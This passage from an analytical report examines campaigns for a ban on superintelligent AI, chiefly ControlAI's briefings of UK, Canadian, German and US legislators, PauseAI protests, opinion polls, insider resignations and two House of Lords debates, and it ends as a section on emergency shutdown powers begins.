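ControlAI says it won its first supporters without "complex political maneuvering". Lobbyists often work through people they already know, adjust their message to the listener and avoid alarming words. ControlAI started with no contacts inside Parliament and decided to give everyone the same message, which included the word "extinction". Several staffers and MPs who saw its draft statement predicted that nobody would sign it with that word in it, and García Martínez admits that at times she believed them.

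She also gives every party the same arguments, since a legislator who found out that she had told another party something different would stop trusting her. In her experience, how a meeting goes depends less on the legislator's party than on whether they have a background in computing or have worked on problems that also require countries to act together, such as climate change.

The signatures proved the staffers wrong, but they do not prove that bluntness works better than caution, because nobody ran the same campaign with a softer text. ControlAI has also been less blunt about its remedy than about the danger. García Martínez writes that conversations turned to prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. The group states its goal openly on its website, but asking for a small commitment before a large one is an old lobbying technique. García Martínez is also willing to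 bargain over any inessential part of a policy.

Some of ControlAI's later work is conventional. The group advises parliamentarians on legislation and amendments and has briefed the prime minister's office. It also drafted a bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and took it to Downing Street.

### The British count

The most complete figures for Britain come from Torchbearer Community, a group that trains people to use the Direct Institutional Plan. Two of its members, one writing as lgonza, counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Westminster accounted for 93, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for the other 32. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with roughly three staff working on the UK Parliament. About 48.5% of the legislators who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting.

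That is a high rate for a stranger's request, and well above the one in three that García Martínez reported a year earlier. But it measures the effect of a briefing only on legislators who accept one, and they are not typical, since a legislator who thinks the subject is absurd can ignore the email.

The rate also implies that many signatures did not come from briefings. If ControlAI briefed about 160 legislators who were not yet supporters, slightly under 80 would have signed afterwards. The other 45 or so must have signed without a meeting or before one. Torchbearer Community attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents, so most of the rest probably came through colleagues. This fits García Martínez's account of support spreading from one parliamentarian to another.

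Her claim that growth became faster is harder to reconcile with the numbers. She describes steady recruitment up to 40 or 50 supporters, after which existing supporters made introductions and each new signature took less effort. ControlAI passed 100 supporters in the week of 11 December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. This was about a year after systematic briefing began, an average of around eight supporters a month. The next 25 or so took almost five months, or about five a month. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the total at "more than 125" on 30 July 2026.

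The public totals show recruitment slowing after December. ControlAI may have recruited the most receptive legislators first, its staff may have moved on to drafting legislation, or Ahmed may have used an old figure. Some of the 125 may have since left office, because Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments on 7 May, two days after the count.

Support is spread unevenly across many parties. ControlAI's public list includes 44 MPs, about 7% of the total. Of these, 25 were among the more than 400 MPs elected for Labour in 2024. All four Greens and all four Plaid Cymru members elected that year have signed, along with five from the Scottish National Party. The list has only three Conservative MPs and one Liberal Democrat, though Conservatives are better represented among the peers, who include Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister. ControlAI has done best in the smallest parties, which have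 the least influence over what a government does.

### What the signatories agreed to

The British *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. In the first, signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. A legislator can sign this without thinking extinction likely, because it only reports what others have said. Signatories do commit themselves to the claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask for Britain to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour had made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs who signed were asking their own government to honour it.

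The statement does not call for a ban or a treaty, so its 125 signatories cannot all be counted as supporters of prohibition, and some have quite different aims. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who also signed, has gone further than the statement. In a commentary for the defence institute RUSI, Browne (2026) argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, since none benefits from a technology that nobody can control.

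A letter of 11 September 2026 gives a better idea of how many would support a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill prohibiting superintelligence and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). If all of them had come from the 93 Westminster signatories, about three-quarters of that group would have gone on to call for a ban. The true proportion is probably lower, because at least one signatory of the letter, the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin, is not on ControlAI's public list.

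Outside Britain, ControlAI asks for a prohibition from the start.

| Text | What signatories want their government to do | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|
| UK statement | Regulate the most powerful AI systems by law | 125 by May 2026 |
| UK letter, September 2026 | Back a ban in Britain and seek an international agreement | More than 70 |
| Canadian statement | Negotiate an international regime, with verification, to prohibit superintelligence | 12 individuals, plus one MP signing for the Bloc Québécois |
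| German statement | The same as in Canada | One in April 2026 |

The last stage of the plan, parliamentary action, depends on a few very committed people. Two Lords debates and an amendment on emergency shutdown powers followed the British briefings. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help and then introduced the September bill, which ControlAI wrote. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. One willing MP is enough to introduce a bill, but passing it takes a majority or the government's support.

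### How the campaign compares with others

Torchbearer Community compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. The monthly rates below are calculated from the totals and durations in that comparison.

| Campaign | What people signed or joined | Total | Duration | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
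| ControlAI | Statement on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge | Call for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | Support for the Climate and Nature Bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Open letters against net zero policies | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 |
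| Results UK | Membership of parliamentary groups | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 0.8 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Membership of a group with broad principles | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Pledge by local councillors | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | 576 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledge by voters | 223,737 voters | 12 months | About 18,600 |

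Of the campaigns that recruited parliamentarians, only the Big Ask was faster. It had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament and about 200,000 members of the public writing to their MPs.

ControlAI's lead shrinks when only MPs, who have the final say on most legislation, are counted. About 46 MPs signed its statement in 16 months, or 2.9 a month. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs at the same rate, which it kept up for more than five years, and the People's Pledge recruited them more than twice as fast. For each person working on Parliament, ControlAI gained 2.6 signatories a month. Zero Hour gained between 1.9 and 3.7, depending on whether it had two such staff or one, though it also had volunteers and more than 75,000 registered supporters.

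The rate also depends on the starting date. Torchbearer Community counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says that ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking them to sign in September. Over 20 months, the rate falls to 6.3. The durations for Results UK and the Conservative Environment Network are counted from when they were founded. ControlAI's large lead over them means little, because neither group existed mainly to collect signatures.

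The commitments are also very different. The Big Ask's MPs signed an early day motion, which records an opinion and hardly ever leads to a vote. Zero Hour asks for support for a specific bill, which is much harder to give. Torchbearer Community rates both Zero Hour's request and ControlAI's as "high". That seems generous to ControlAI, whose signatories endorse regulation in general terms and don't have to defend any particular clause.

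ControlAI had a harder start than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge, because almost nobody in Parliament had discussed its subject before and it had to explain the problem before asking anyone to act. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI's cross-party support may also make it more durable. The Conservative Environment Network, which recruited from one party, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 at the 2024 election.

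Torchbearer Community collaborates with ControlAI and has ControlAI staff among its founders and members. ControlAI supplied many of the figures about itself and commented on a draft of the post, which discloses all this and invites criticism. The post compares ControlAI with well-known and relatively successful campaigns, which if anything makes the comparison harder for ControlAI. The conflict of interest matters more for the post's conclusion that further funding for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. A table of signing speeds cannot support that conclusion. The Big Ask ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum that took Britain out of the EU, but ControlAI's signatures have not yet changed any law.

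### Who meets ministers

Torchbearer Community also counted ministerial meetings about AI. Official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 record at least 530 for the AI industry and its allies, and about one for ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, had 314 such meetings, nearly five a week. Industry voices outnumbered all others there by 8.7 to one. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department's ministers, while all non-industry organisations combined had 28.

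The comparison of 530 meetings with one is unfair, as the post acknowledges. More than 50 organisations held the 530 meetings, an average of about ten each. Companies also meet ministers about investment, data centres and public contracts, and few of those meetings can have been about superintelligence. Most importantly, ControlAI had focused on Parliament, and its 160 meetings with legislators are not in the count because MPs do not have to disclose whom they meet. Companies' meetings with MPs are also missing, although several MPs told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them.

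The ratio of 8.7 to one is more useful because it compares meetings of the same type in the same department. It suggests that the ministers responsible for AI hear mostly from companies that want to build it. Meetings don't prove influence, and ministers can hardly make AI policy without talking to the industry. But ministers rather than backbenchers decide whether a bill gets government time, and ControlAI has much less access to them than to Parliament. In December 2025, when the campaign had passed 100 supporters, the government responded that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. In September 2026, the government told the 70 signatories of the letter that their bill was not the right approach.

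### Canada, Germany and Washington

ControlAI regards Britain as a proof of concept and has repeated the method elsewhere with very few people. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 legislators in roughly nine months, a faster pace per person than the British team's. The staff member could point to British parliamentarians who had already signed.

The Canadian *Campaign Statement* compares the extinction risk from AI with that of nuclear war and calls on Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. It lists eight MPs and four senators as individual supporters, including the former cabinet ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats in 2025. Twelve individual supporters from about 100 meetings is a far lower rate than in Britain, as one would expect when the request is for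 a ban. Including the Bloc's MPs would bring the total to over 30, but they signed as a party and may not all have been briefed.

The clearest result in Canada was a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, which Andrea Miotti (2026) attributes to ControlAI's work. Miotti testified with a colleague. The other witnesses included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, and Connor Leahy, co-founder of Miotti's former employer, Conjecture. Many of these witnesses already campaign on the issue, and Krueger has endorsed ControlAI's Canadian statement, so their agreement was to be expected. Unlike private briefings, the hearings put the argument on the parliamentary record, but neither Miotti nor Torchbearer Community reports any committee finding or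 recommendation from them.

The German campaign is at an earlier stage. ControlAI has one staff member there too, and by March 2026 the Canadian and German campaigns together had briefed more than 100 legislators, twice as many as two months earlier. The German *Campaign Statement* has the same wording as the Canadian one. ControlAI had forgotten to change the country in the English version, so German legislators were asking Canada to negotiate. The German statement's only listed supporter in April was Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democrat in the Bundestag.

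In the United States, ControlAI has found members of Congress much harder to meet in person. With little more than one full-time employee, it briefed 18 of the 535 members in about nine months, along with staff in more than 90 congressional offices. The staff meetings are useful because staff do much of the detailed work in Congress, but a staffer cannot take a public position for a senator. The group has also moved more quickly to legislation there. Miotti says it has given offices in both parties a draft bill prohibiting superintelligence. Alex Amadori of ControlAI has invited Americans to join volunteer groups that will brief their own federal representatives.

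The opposition is also larger in Washington. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. These lobbyists also work on issues such as tax and privacy, so the figure overstates the companies' lobbying on AI, as the ministerial count does in Britain.

ControlAI thinks money would overcome these limits. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that about $50 million a year would give the group a real chance of securing an international prohibition within a few years. ControlAI posted the plan on the forum LessWrong under the title *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, with a footnote saying that the probabilities came "mostly" from gut feeling.

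A commenter on the same proposal objected, more basically, that the plan treats a conflict of interests as a lack of information. ControlAI had already argued in the discussion that it wants to inform the public as well as legislators, so that governments come under pressure to regulate. The British campaign gives some support to both views. Most parliamentarians knew very little about AI, and nearly half of those who were briefed signed. But the prime minister's office has been briefed too, and the government still refuses to back a ban. Ministers who understand the argument but put economic growth first will not change their minds because someone explains it again, although they might if enough of their own MPs threatened to vote against them.

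## Protests, open letters and messages from constituents

Ministers who already know the argument for a ban may still respond to voters. Public pressure works only if people worry about advanced AI, some of them march or write to their representatives, and legislators decide that ignoring them is riskier than acting. There is good evidence that people worry, but weaker evidence for the other two steps.

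### How PauseAI expects protests to lead to a treaty

According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, most people already want AI to slow down, but the race between companies and countries prevents a pause, as does a widespread failure to grasp how fast AI is improving. PauseAI also argues that no country will stop alone.

The first outcome is a treaty. A few governments would open negotiations, probably at a summit, and others would join later. PauseAI cites as precedents the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Both are imperfect, because few armies had come to depend on blinding lasers and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. The second outcome is a halt in the supply of chips. Nearly all AI training chips depend on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. PauseAI argues that the whole industry would stop if any of the three did, but AI companies could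 keep training on the chips they already own. The supplier would also have to give up much of its revenue.

Protests serve both aims by attracting press coverage and new members, who then become amateur lobbyists. PauseAI's guide for local organisers describes a model campaign in an American district. Volunteers place 10 opinion pieces and letters in local newspapers, generate 50 phone calls and 50 letters to congressional offices, and hold public events. They also meet with the offices to ask them to support a treaty publicly. The guide states the underlying assumption that elected officials respond more to a highly visible cause with substantial public pressure behind it.

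### What a small movement has achieved

PauseAI had groups in 17 countries by October 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reposted press report. Almost all its workers are volunteers, and an undated PauseAI funding plan lists reserves of about €90,000. The British chapter has published the most detail. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, its director, Joseph Miller (2026), puts its costs at about £100,000 a year. About 20 volunteers each do more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month, and perhaps 100 turn up fairly reliably when asked.

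The chapter's clearest success with legislators came in August 2025, when 63 UK politicians signed its open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The letter accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller notes this sequence, but Google may have planned to give access anyway. The letter was also easy for politicians to sign, because it asked a company to keep its word and did not commit them to supporting a pause.

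In December 2025 PauseAI UK helped to organise a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs hold debates without binding votes. The group sent a memo to every MP, and Miller believes three of them, all from outside the governing party, used its notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed one of the group's amendments to a cybersecurity bill. A film screening in Parliament two months before the debate had drawn two MPs, one peer and a few staff.

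In February 2026 the chapter held a training weekend in Brussels, with a public conference in the European Parliament. That month it also co-organised a march past technology companies' offices in London, which Miller called the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reported a peak crowd of about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Many had come with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm AI already does.

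Miller estimated that attendance was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, a march in November 2026 would have drawn about 700 people. A commenter pointed out that the February figure included another organisation's supporters, and Miller agreed that nobody should take the exact rate seriously. Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported "hundreds" at PauseAI UK's November march, which is too imprecise to show whether attendance had grown.

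Attendance at protests in San Francisco showed no clear growth between July and November 2026. More than 200 people joined a march in July under the slogan Stop the AI Race, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. They wanted an international agreement that included China to halt the training of more powerful models. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported dozens at the next march, on 17 September, after weeks of alarming news about AI. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 people protested outside its offices and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026)).

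Miller describes two ways in which a movement this small could eventually matter. In one, 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby on every AI question, with 20 in each MP's constituency, although 20 in each of Britain's 650 constituencies would take 13,000. He gave this scenario about a 20% chance of happening before AI transforms society, or 50% if he had ten staff. Growing from 100 volunteers to 10,000 would take nearly seven doublings, or almost four years at the growth rate he estimated for protests.

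In the other scenario, an AI disaster frightens the public, PauseAI UK brings a million people to Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations. The commenter put the odds at about 0.5% by multiplying a 50% chance that growth continues, a 10% chance of the right kind of disaster and a 10% chance that the government gives way. Miller replied that the last two chances are linked, because a government is much more likely to give way after a disaster, and he raised the chance of the disaster to 30%. His objection is sound, but the scenario still needs a disaster large enough to shock a country and small enough to leave time for a treaty.

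Protesters have previously succeeded without a catastrophe. According to *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, campaigns against genetically modified food brought about a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s, although there had been no clear "warning shot" and biotech companies probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies did when the study appeared. The moratorium gave Europeans who did not want to eat modified food most of what they wanted, although American farmers kept growing the crops. But a European halt to superintelligence would protect nobody if an American or Chinese company built it.

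Some activists think marches are too mild. Pull the Plug, which has about 300 members, interrupts industry events. One member's outburst at a London AI conference received 153,000 likes on Instagram, a far larger audience than any of the marches had in person. Most other AI campaigns reject such tactics. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Legislators might reasonably ask why people who expect extinction don't take stronger action, though previous movements suggest that violence would only make things worse.

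### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, launched the best-known open letter calling for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should lift only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports going ahead. An introductory paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

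The statement would allow the ban to be lifted once there was consensus and enough public support, which puts it close to PauseAI's position. It doesn't specify who would measure the consensus, how much public support would be enough, or whether the prohibition would come through a treaty or national law. This vagueness makes it easier to sign, and people who disagree on many other issues did so. The signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The newsletter also highlights seven former members of Congress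 from both parties, who can no longer vote on legislation.

The public signature count has grown slowly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 soon after the launch. In late July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Anyone in the world can sign the Statement, while a petition on the UK Parliament's website needs 100,000 British signatures before MPs consider it for debate.

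### How the question changes the answer

Campaigners can cite polls with much larger numbers. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the Future of Life Institute's own polling, 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. Polls from September 2026 gave very different impressions of how many Americans want a halt.

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. Sixty-eight per cent of voters supported pausing advanced AI temporarily and prohibiting superintelligence permanently, and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% were in favour. A few days later, Public First, polling for Politico, asked Americans whether AI development should pause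 to reduce the risks or continue. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% chose a pause, as did 44% of Trump voters.

One sample was of likely voters and the other of adults, but the choices offered probably explain more of the 20-point gap. The first question described a proposal and asked people to support or oppose it. The second also gave them a reason to reject a pause. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same Politico survey in six countries, paraphrases the alternative as continuing work on more powerful models in the expectation of great benefits for humanity. With that alternative, support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States. These figures are more reliable for campaigners because opponents of a real bill would mention the benefits.

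Support for a halt falls again when people can choose something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans preferred slowing AI down to stopping it completely, which very few wanted. Some of Politico's 48% may therefore want what Amodei calls pacing and have chosen "pause" as the closest option.

Polls that mention China have found support for both caution and speed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* offered a choice between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose careful development. In the CBS survey, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Respondents can hold both views until someone tells them that care might mean losing the race. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* describes a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation,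 in which the pollster put this argument about China in five ways and a majority rejected it every time. In the same poll, 63% said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

General questions about regulation are more neutral and get steadier majorities. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast.

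| Pollster and sponsor | Date | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
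| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Options included slowing down and stopping | Very few want a complete stop |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | US adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 1,330 respondents | Too little regulation, about right or too much | 65%, 26%, 8% |
| Beacon Research and Shaw & Company for Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered US voters | Careful development or speed to stay ahead of China | About 80% careful, 20% speed |
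| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% yes |

A legislator could fairly conclude from these polls that most people want stricter rules and slower development, and that about half would accept a pause. The evidence that a majority supports an outright ban comes mainly from questions that presented one side's arguments.

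### Whether anyone votes on it

Legislators also need to know whether voters would punish them for doing nothing. An opinion poll can't show that, because people readily call things important when their answer has no consequences for them. In the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting jobs.

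Extinction ranks well down the list when pollsters ask about several dangers of AI. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% a high risk of many job losses, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Among Republicans, 24% saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. Half of all respondents said AI was good for them personally, so many voters who fear AI would also notice if it stopped improving.

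Data centre construction, which about two-thirds of Americans oppose, is the AI issue that has clearly reached elections. Common Dreams reports that William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won a Democratic nomination for the House in Michigan partly by appealing to this opposition, and then called for a pause on both data centres and AI models. His campaign suggests how a local grievance could bring votes to a wider cause. ControlAI has chosen not to try this, stating that it does not support data centre moratoriums, because they do not deal with the extinction risk. That keeps its message consistent, but it also separates the group from the voters most likely to act on their opinion of AI.

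So far, the parties have had little reason to compete for these voters. In the AP-NORC poll, two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either major party would handle it better.

### What an email to a legislator achieves

ControlAI's website lets people send a message to their representative in a few minutes. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza and their co-author estimate that these emails alone produced 5 to 10 signatures on the campaign statement, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Nearly half of ControlAI's briefings with legislators who had not yet signed ended in a signature, so one briefing produced about as many signatures as 500 to 1,000 emails.

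The comparison makes emails look worse than they are. Briefings take up staff time, while volunteers write the emails at almost no cost to ControlAI. Peers have no constituents, so the signatures won by emails probably came from MPs and members of the devolved parliaments. About 78 of these legislators had signed, which would mean that emails produced between 6% and 13% of their signatures. Some emails may also have persuaded a legislator to accept a briefing, which would then be credited with the signature. However, the estimate is based on information from ControlAI, and nobody compared legislators who received emails with similar ones who did not.

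Other campaigns have also needed many letter-writers. The Big Ask needed about 485 for each MP who signed its motion, though MPs sign such motions more readily. Getting concerned people to write is also hard. Greenpeace's Climate Vote produced only 10,315 emails to candidates, fewer than one for every 20 pledges it collected from voters.

At the British rate, PauseAI's model campaign of 50 letters and 50 calls would not be expected to win a single signature. It may do better, because a phone call or an original letter takes more effort than an email sent through a campaign website, and because the letters and calls all go to one district's representative and senators instead of across the country. Nobody has published a conversion rate for PauseAI's campaign.

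The American numbers are larger but harder to interpret. ControlAI reports that it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages asking their elected officials to support legislation against superintelligence. If all of them had gone to Congress, that would be about 360 per member. ControlAI does not estimate how many officials changed their position as a result.

### Warnings from inside the companies

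Some of the strongest pressure in 2026 came from people who build AI. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and went much further than the cautious "Pacing the Frontier" letter. He accused Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building it earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts.

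Coxon was a useful witness for the campaigns because he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, so he gained nothing from raising its value. However, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had worked there for only four months, after a longer period at OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what the pressure of the race would lead it to do.

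Colleagues who had not resigned then supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that the risk from present models was low but put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). His admission may be more damaging than the resignation, because a company can more easily dismiss the concerns of a new employee who leaves than those of the person who leads its work on the problem. Protesters took his estimate to Downing Street the following week (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026).

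Coxon's position differs from ControlAI's. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as optimistic about agreements between American companies to pace development. He thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. A handful of other employees, at companies that employ thousands, have backed a permanent prohibition. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI gave a statement in support of the Sanders and Casar bill, and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe (Global News).

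Coxon's posts immediately increased recruitment to PauseAI. Weekly volunteer sign-ups had already doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face attack, and they reached 681 in the week he resigned, Formosa Deportiva reports. But the San Francisco march nine days after his resignation was smaller than July's, even though its organisers were urging OpenAI and Anthropic employees to follow his example.

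His effect on legislators is harder to find. Sanders and Casar announced their bill the week before he resigned, so he cannot have inspired it. Data for Progress published its poll showing 68% support only a day after he resigned, too soon for his warning to explain the result. Sanders did cite the insiders' warnings as proof that Washington had to intervene, but he already believed that.

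## The superintelligence bill in the UK Parliament

Peers who had worked with ControlAI raised superintelligence in the House of Lords twice in January 2026. In March an MP proposed emergency powers to shut AI systems down. In September he introduced a bill that would make building superintelligence in Britain a crime, but none of these efforts has changed the law.

### Two debates in the Lords

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January by thanking ControlAI for helping him with his speech. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international agreement against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

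Most speakers shared his alarm but worried about different things. Baroness Kidron feared that Britain would come to depend on American systems that it could not inspect or abandon. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that language models would ever match human intelligence and was more concerned about relying on AI during power cuts. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, called for a ban on superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it. He also asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

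Baroness Harding, another Conservative, suggested a British precedent. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into human embryo research. Her committee proposed that scientists should not keep an embryo alive for more than 14 days, when they could do so for only a couple of days. Other countries adopted similar limits without a treaty. The example appeals to people who want a law before the technology exists, but the comparison is imperfect. Warnock reported in 1984, and the limit became law only in 1990, through a government bill. A foreign laboratory that ignored the limit also put nobody in Britain at risk, whereas campaigners argue that a superintelligence built abroad would endanger everyone.

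Lord Leong, replying for the government, said the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models and ministers were funding research into keeping AI controllable. He said existing regulators would oversee most AI "at the point of use", so a medical regulator, for example, would check a diagnostic tool. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this let developers of general AI avoid regulation. Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

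Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Ten peers spoke before the minister did, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), and five of them supported a moratorium or a prohibition. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because Donald Trump's administration would probably obstruct it. Lord Tarassenko, who had consulted colleagues at AISI, called a moratorium unenforceable. Lord Patel agreed that moratoriums do not work, and Lord Stevenson, also from Labour, asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

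Lord Markham, a Conservative, made the most detailed case against a moratorium. He argued that North Korea had managed to build nuclear weapons even though they require enriched uranium and large facilities that other countries can watch. He thought superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would leave it to North Korea or al-Qaeda. His comparison is doubtful at present because the data centres that train frontier models are hard to hide, but it will become more plausible as algorithms improve. Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, and Markham's objection is weaker against that than against a law that binds only Britain, which is what ControlAI wanted Parliament to pass first.

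Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium, and said she could not speculate about legislation. She argued that leading in the development and use of AI would keep Britain "safest of all". Hunt had blamed the danger on AI companies that felt compelled to move faster because their competitors did. Both debates were "questions for short debate", which end without a vote, so the government had to answer but ministers did not have to act.

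### The amendment on emergency shutdowns

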